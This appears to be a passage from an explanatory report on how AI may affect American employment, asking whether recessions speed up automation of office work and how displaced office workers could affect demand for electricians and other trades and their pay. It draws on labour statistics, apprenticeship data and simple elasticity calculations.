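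One of Goldman's findings does not fit the present slump well. In 19 of the 25 occupations, the rate at which people left or lost their jobs rose, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In American payroll records since 2022, by contrast, separations have fallen, and the weakness in jobs exposed to AI has come from reduced hiring. Either AI has not yet affected office jobs the way earlier technologies affected typists and travel agents, or it is affecting them differently.

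### Few hires and few layoffs

Economists call the American labour market of 2026 "low-hire, low-fire". *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers hired 5.4 million people in September, or 3.4 percent of total employment, and laid off 1.6 million, or 1 percent. In early November, the four-week average of new weekly claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000, the lowest on record.

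Such a market is comfortable for people with jobs but difficult for those looking for work. The Miami Herald cites a June 2026 survey by GMAC, an association of business schools, in which one in three employers said they had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring. In a New York Fed survey, only about 15 percent of service firms that use AI said they had hired fewer people. The surveys cover different employers and use different questions, so neither gives a reliable national figure.

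Goldman's economists expect the low-hire, low-fire market to last through 2027. They forecast 2.4 percent economic growth and no recession that year, and expect AI to displace more workers in later years. Zhao reports that most of AI's effect on productivity also lies ahead, since only 23 percent of American establishments use it in some of their regular work.

Sceptics think the layoffs may never come. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that as AI takes over the core tasks of a job, the work of checking and supervising them grows. The political writer Richard Hanania suggests that managers keep people for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame.

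These arguments lead to different expectations for a recession. If Hanania is right, companies may be employing staff they could do without, and a fall in profits would make it harder to afford to keep them. If Narayanan is right, the staff are still doing necessary work, and a recession would not make them replaceable.

Both Goldman's thesis and the view that AI cannot yet replace many people predict few layoffs while the economy grows. Today's low layoffs are therefore not evidence that companies are postponing job cuts.

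Office industries may already have had their own slump in 2022 and 2023, even though national output kept growing. A software company that was short of money had the same reasons to reorganise as it would in a recession, and this could have made part of the fall in hiring permanent. Vacancies have partly recovered since May 2025, which suggests that at least some of the fall was temporary.

### What would the next recession show?

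If recessions speed up automation, the next one should reduce employment in AI-exposed office occupations by more than their past sensitivity to unemployment would predict. Experienced staff should lose jobs as well as beginners, because companies would be cutting existing posts, not just hiring fewer beginners. Output in the affected industries should then recover well before employment does, as it did across the economy after the dot-com bust, and, most importantly, the lost jobs should not return.

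The thesis would be wrong about AI if employment in exposed occupations fell no further than in comparable past recessions, and those occupations then regained their earlier share of all jobs within two or three years of output recovering. It would be wrong about timing if companies laid off large numbers of office workers while the economy was growing strongly, because AI would then be replacing people without a slump.

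A recession that began with a collapse in AI investment would be harder to interpret. Technology companies would cut staff because they had run out of money, whether or not AI could do the work, and AI services might become more expensive. Construction and office jobs could also disappear at the same time, much as the end of the housing boom eliminated construction jobs that had masked the decline of manufacturing. Researchers could not tell which office jobs were permanently lost until the economy recovered.

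Researchers can start testing the thesis before a national recession, because some cities and industries are always doing worse than others. They could use Hershbein and Kahn's method to compare areas whose industries have weakened since 2024 with areas whose industries have not. If companies in the weaker areas use more AI but employ just as many people in AI-exposed office jobs once local demand recovers, the evidence that slumps lead to automation will be much weaker.

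## If office work is automated, will the trades stay in demand?

If AI permanently took over much of today's office work, plumbers and electricians would still keep much of their work as long as robots could not do jobs like mending a burst pipe or replacing a fuse box. Their pay is less secure, because former office workers could compete with them for jobs or no longer be able to afford to hire them.

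### How automation in offices affects building sites

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which an employer can give to a person or a machine. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) summarises the three effects of better machines in this model. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces demand for workers. They also lower costs, so customers buy more, which raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks. And they may create new tasks that people do better than machines. Total demand for labour can rise or fall, depending on the size of each effect.

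Automating only office work can still increase demand for the trades by lowering the cost of building. Suppose a clinic costs $1 million to build, including $200,000 for design, permits, accounts and other office work. If AI halves the office costs, the clinic costs 10 percent less. If clients order 0.5 percent more building for each 1 percent fall in price, they will order about 5 percent more, and contractors will need about 5 percent more electricians.

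If AI does the paperwork only slightly more cheaply than the staff it replaces, clients save almost nothing and order few extra buildings, but just as many office workers lose their jobs as if the savings were large. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "so-so" technology. Tradespeople should therefore gain more from very capable AI than from AI that is barely good enough to replace a clerk, at least until AI can control robots that do the tradespeople's work.

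The American economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why work that is hard to automate becomes more expensive relative to other work. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more in an hour. Concert halls still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so tickets become more expensive relative to factory goods. Similarly, if preparing a firm's accounts and rewiring a room both cost $500, and AI cuts the cost of the accounts to $100, rewiring the room will cost five times as much as the accounts even if the electrician's pay doesn't rise.

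The musicians in Baumol's example earned more because other employers competed for them. If AI replaces accountants instead of making them more productive, employers will compete less for workers, and some former accountants may train as electricians. Baumol's argument is therefore a good reason to expect repairs to become more expensive relative to office services, but a weaker reason to expect higher pay in the trades.

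### What 10 percent more electricians would do to pay

The effect of newcomers on pay depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage fall in the number of electricians customers hire for each 1 percent rise in electricians' pay. Let S be the number of electricians compared with today, and D the number customers would hire at today's pay, also compared with today. Then:

New pay ÷ old pay = (D ÷ S)^(1/e)

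The United States had about 821,000 electricians in 2025, with median pay of $63,190, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. A 10 percent increase in the number of electricians, or about 82,000 people, would make S equal to 1.1. The table shows the resulting change in pay for three illustrative elasticities.

| Demand at today's pay | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
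| Falls by 10 percent | −33% | −18% | −10% |
| Stays the same | −17% | −9% | −5% |
| Grows by 10 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grows by 15 percent | +9% | +5% | +2% |

The elasticity of demand for electricians is plausibly below 1 for large buildings, because their pay is a small part of the total cost and most states require a licence to do the work. Demand from households is probably more elastic, because they can put off rewiring. Licensing protects electricians from untrained competitors, but it also leaves customers without a substitute, so pay falls further when there are too many licence holders. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no growth in demand, median pay would fall to about $52,200, close to the $50,980 median for all occupations.

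If pay fell, some electricians would leave the trade, which would limit the fall. If 1 percent of them left for each 1 percent fall in pay, and the elasticity of demand were 1, the same number of newcomers would reduce pay by about 5 percent instead of 9.

The effect on pay also depends on how quickly new electricians enter the trade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of electricians will grow by 9 percent between 2025 and 2035, partly because of data centres and the power grid. If demand grows at that rate, a 10 percent increase in supply spread over the decade would barely affect pay. If all the newcomers arrived within three years, pay would fall by about 7 percent, assuming an elasticity of 1.

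### When data-centre building slows

If data centres employ about one in ten electricians, a sudden stop in building them would reduce demand for electricians by roughly 10 percent, as in the first row of the table. In written testimony to Congress for a contractors' association, Natasha Sherwood said data centres made up only 2.3 percent of American construction spending, although spending on them had risen 29.1 percent in a year. Private spending on non-residential building overall had fallen for seven straight months and was nearly 8 percent below its December 2023 peak. The construction industry could survive losing such a small part of its business, but electricians would have trouble finding other new buildings to work on.

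Data-centre construction is less likely to stop suddenly if AI is replacing office workers, because companies will need data centres to run it. But installation work will shrink once companies have most of the data centres they need. That could be the worst time for electricians if many former office workers are still looking for a new occupation. If AI disappoints, electricians will lose data-centre work sooner, but fewer office workers will need to change occupation.

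### Customers with less money

Many of the people who pay for new kitchens and bathrooms work in offices. Manning and Aguirre cite a study which found that when a member of a Danish household lost a job, the household cut its spending by 30 percent of the lost income. At that rate, a household whose income fell by $50,000 would spend $15,000 less a year. A renovation is easier to postpone than most other spending. If office workers provided half of a plumber's income and cut their orders by a fifth, the plumber would lose a tenth of that income.

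When automation reduces what employers spend on wages, the savings go to company owners as profit or to customers through lower prices, and both groups can hire tradespeople. But owners tend to be richer, and richer people save more of each extra dollar. The national drop in demand for tradespeople would probably be modest, though a plumber in a suburb full of laid-off office workers could lose a lot of work. There is little evidence on this so far, because most of the missing office jobs come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs of homeowners.

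### Robots and AI tools

The usual measure of AI exposure covers only language models, so electricians' low scores are not evidence that their work is safe from robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists reading blueprints and finding faults among electricians' tasks, as well as installing and repairing equipment. AI can already help with blueprints and diagnosis, but a person still has to reach the broken part and replace it.

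Suppose a repair takes four hours, two of them spent finding the fault, and an AI tool halves the diagnosis time. The job now takes three hours, so the price falls by a quarter. If customers order 0.5 percent more repairs for each 1 percent fall in price, they will order about 15 percent more, and total hours of work will fall by about 13 percent. Hours would rise if this elasticity of demand were above 1. Easier diagnosis could also let less experienced people do the work, which would put further pressure on pay, although licensing rules would slow this down.

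Robots will probably take over new installation before repairs. According to the Bureau, wiring a new building is often less complicated than maintaining an old one because the wiring is easier to reach. A large data centre also has long rows of similar equipment, whereas a repair may involve a cramped space that nobody has opened for decades. Contractors can already buy machines that drill holes in ceilings or print a building's layout on its floor. These machines do a small part of the job, but they show that automation can start on the sites now driving demand for electricians.

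### How many people are training?

Enrolment in trade courses is growing, but other fields are attracting more students. The table uses figures from CC Daily's *Certificate programs continue to lead enrollment growth* (2026) to show how enrolment at American community colleges changed between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

| Field | Change | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics and repair | +9.8% | +11,934 |
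| Health professions | +7.1% | +53,628 |
| Computing | −11.2% | −24,679 |

Enrolment in undergraduate certificates, many of them vocational, had already grown by 6.6 percent in autumn 2025, compared with 1.2 percent for bachelor's degrees, according to University Business' *Community colleges, certificates shine as fall enrollment hits 3-year stride*. The mechanic and repair courses in the table train car mechanics and heating technicians. Courses for electricians come under construction trades instead, so the figures are only an indirect guide to the supply of electricians.

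Growth in vocational enrolment may be slowing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) found that enrolment at mainly vocational two-year colleges rose by only 2.8 percent in spring 2026, after two years of strong growth. The center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) found that total community-college enrolment grew by 1.2 percent in the autumn, while the number of 18-year-old undergraduates at all colleges fell slightly.

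Some people leaving office careers are choosing work with people or with their hands. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes a marketing student who became a primary-school teacher after seeing ChatGPT do tasks from his internship. Yoder also reports that researchers have little information on how many people are changing direction because of AI. The more widely people leaving office careers spread across teaching, health care and the trades, the less likely a glut in any one occupation becomes.

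Apprenticeships are a better measure of the future supply of electricians. The number of active apprentices in all fields rose from nearly 318,000 in 2014 to about 680,000 in 2024, according to CC Daily's *New stats on registered apprenticeships*. But JFF, an organisation that promotes work-based training, reports in *Reaching the Goal of One Million Apprenticeships* (2026) that annual growth has been slowing since it reached 6.2 percent in 2023.

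The U.S. Department of Labor's *Construction* (2026) gives a more dramatic picture of that industry. It states that the number of construction apprentices rose by 28 percent in five years, but its yearly figures, from 308,000 in 2021 to 480,000 in 2025, imply a rise of 56 percent. Almost two-thirds of the increase came in 2024 alone. A change in how officials collected the data probably explains part of that jump, since the number of apprentices in all fields grew much more slowly.

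### Why many apprentices never qualify

An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year plus classes, and most states then require a licensing exam. Many people drop out. JFF cites an analysis which found that only 46.8 percent of apprentices who started in 2017, across all occupations, had finished within six years.

*Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* (Srikanth, Baker and colleagues, 2024) followed 335,212 construction apprentices over a decade. By the end, 24.8 percent had finished, 40.1 percent had dropped out and 35 percent were still training. The often-quoted completion rate of 25 percent is too low because it includes apprentices who are still training and may yet finish. Among those who had finished or dropped out, 38 percent had finished, and the eventual rate will be higher still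 if people who drop out tend to do so early.

Apprentice electricians in union programmes drop out less often. AIR's *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (2024) found that about 32 percent of them fail to finish. Srikanth and colleagues found that the odds of dropping out were 77 percent higher for non-union apprentices than for otherwise similar union ones. Yet the number of construction apprentices has risen by more than 60 percent since 2020 in non-union programmes, compared with about 20 percent in union ones, according to Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists*. If non-union dropout rates stay high, the number of new electricians will grow more slowly than the number of apprentices.

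A slump in construction would delay qualification further. Bilginsoy's *The Hazards of Training* (2003) found that apprenticeships take longer when unemployment is high. Apprentices need paid hours on site to qualify, and contractors with little work can't provide them.

### Should we expect a glut?

A national glut of electricians is unlikely in the next few years. Independent Electrical Contractors, a trade association, estimates that between 38,000 and 43,000 people completed four- or five-year construction apprenticeships in 2025, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 72,700 openings a year for electricians alone. The gap between those numbers does not measure a shortage, because electricians can also qualify in other ways.

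The association overstates the shortage, however, when it says the industry needs 80,000 "net new" electricians a year. Most openings replace electricians who leave, and the Bureau projects a net increase of 75,900 over the decade, or about 7,600 a year. Planning training places for 80,000 extra electricians a year would quickly produce a glut.

Adding 82,000 electricians over five years, on top of replacing those who leave, would take about 16,400 extra qualified people a year. Contractors would have to take on about 35,000 more apprentices each year if 47 percent finished, or about 24,000 if 68 percent did. Apprenticeships in all American occupations take in roughly 300,000 people a year. Contractors could manage this expansion during a long boom, but most of the new electricians would qualify in the early 2030s, when data-centre building may have slowed.

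The number of people who might want those places is much larger. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI could displace up to 9 percent of American workers, which would be about 14 million people. If one in 175 of them became an electrician, the trade would grow by 10 percent. About four million Americans also turn 18 each year. If an extra 1 percent of them completed a construction apprenticeship, the number of people completing one each year would roughly double.

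Limited training places and licensing requirements would keep most displaced office workers out of electrical work for years, so a glut of workers would probably appear first in jobs that are easier to enter. Former clerks could look for work as painters or labourers within weeks. Manning and Aguirre make a similar point about child care, which has low AI exposure but could become much more precarious if many displaced clerical workers moved into it. Pay in trades with fewer barriers to entry could therefore fall while licensed electricians remained hard to find.

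### Can office workers become electricians?

Manning and Aguirre estimated how well workers in 356 American occupations could cope with losing their jobs. They ranked the occupations by combining four equally weighted measures: workers' savings, how closely their skills match those of other jobs, how many jobs there are where they live, and the share of them aged 55 or over. A score of 75 means the average worker in an occupation is better placed to cope than 75 percent of American workers. The table compares these scores with AI exposure for some office occupations.

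| Occupation | AI exposure, percent | Adaptability score | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million have occupations with above-average adaptability. Another 6.1 million are in the least adaptable quarter, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Electricians combine low exposure with high adaptability, so those who lost data-centre work should find it easier than most people to move to other work.

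The skills measure compares each occupation with all others, giving more weight to those that are large or growing, so a marketing manager can score well by having skills that suit other office jobs. The manager's score of 100 therefore does not mean that they could easily become an electrician. If AI also reduced demand for other office jobs, the manager would have fewer jobs to move to, and Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their index may not hold if AI makes whole sets of skills redundant. Savings could still support the manager through several years of lower pay.

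Whether retraining pays depends largely on what the person could earn otherwise. Suppose an apprentice electrician starts on half of the median electrician's pay and gets 10 percentage points more each year, earning about $221,000 over a five-year apprenticeship. Someone who could otherwise earn $50,000 a year in an office would give up about $29,000 during training and recover it in just over two years as a qualified electrician. Someone who could earn $60,000 in an office would give up about $79,000 and need 25 years to recover it. Most people would therefore have little financial reason to switch until their prospects in office work had become much worse, and by then they might be too old to benefit.

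Older people already do worse after losing a job. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei studied workers who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). These workers took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The extra time they needed to return to full-time jobs was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over, and about three weeks for younger people.

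These are early results from a small wave of layoffs, and jobs exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so AI may not have caused the whole delay. But the age pattern matches earlier experience. Mei found that younger, college-educated and urban workers who lost jobs to technology in past decades lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as other such workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed people who had lost a long-held job for any reason between 2023 and 2025. By January 2026, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

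The kind of job people move to also affects how well their earnings recover. Manning and Aguirre cite research showing that displaced workers who moved to more skilled jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did. A former administrator who qualifies as an electrician might catch up, but one who takes labouring work is less likely to. Other research they cite finds that older people are less likely to retrain, so those who most need a new occupation may be the least likely to enter a trade through an apprenticeship.

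### Should young people choose a trade?

Some young people have already chosen the trades. AFP's *Job Forever* (2026) describes a New Yorker who left college after three years to train as an electrician, and *She went to college to become a social worker* (Hsu, 2026) reports on college graduates who have started apprenticeships for job security.

There is a good case for advising people to learn a trade. Apprentices earn money while they train and usually finish without student debt, and the median electrician earns about a quarter more than the median American worker. Most openings replace people who leave, so a newcomer does not need the data-centre boom to last. Buildings will also need repairs even if AI replaces accountants. For someone who would otherwise become a receptionist or an office clerk, an electrician's apprenticeship looks like a clear improvement.

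Critics can cite Fortune's (2026) report that most data still suggest people with bachelor's degrees earn more over their careers and face less unemployment. The median pay for electricians also leaves out people who quit their apprenticeships. Construction has deep slumps, the work is physically hard, and common injuries include shocks, falls and burns. Mei's finding that graduates recover better from technological job losses suggests that a degree could be useful even if AI eliminates the first job it leads to.

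The average advantage of a degree may not hold for today's students, because the evidence for it comes largely from people who graduated before AI could do much office work. The case for entering a trade may not hold either, because it depends on fairly few people doing the same. A student who could become a nurse has less reason to choose a trade for safety alone, since AI does not obviously threaten nursing.

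A licensed trade with plenty of repair work offers more protection than one that is easy to enter or depends on new construction. An 18-year-old who starts an apprenticeship in 2027 will qualify in about 2032 and could work until the 2070s, so robots may be a greater risk to that career than a glut of electricians. Skills that carry over to other kinds of work, such as running a business or maintaining automated equipment, would be a useful hedge.
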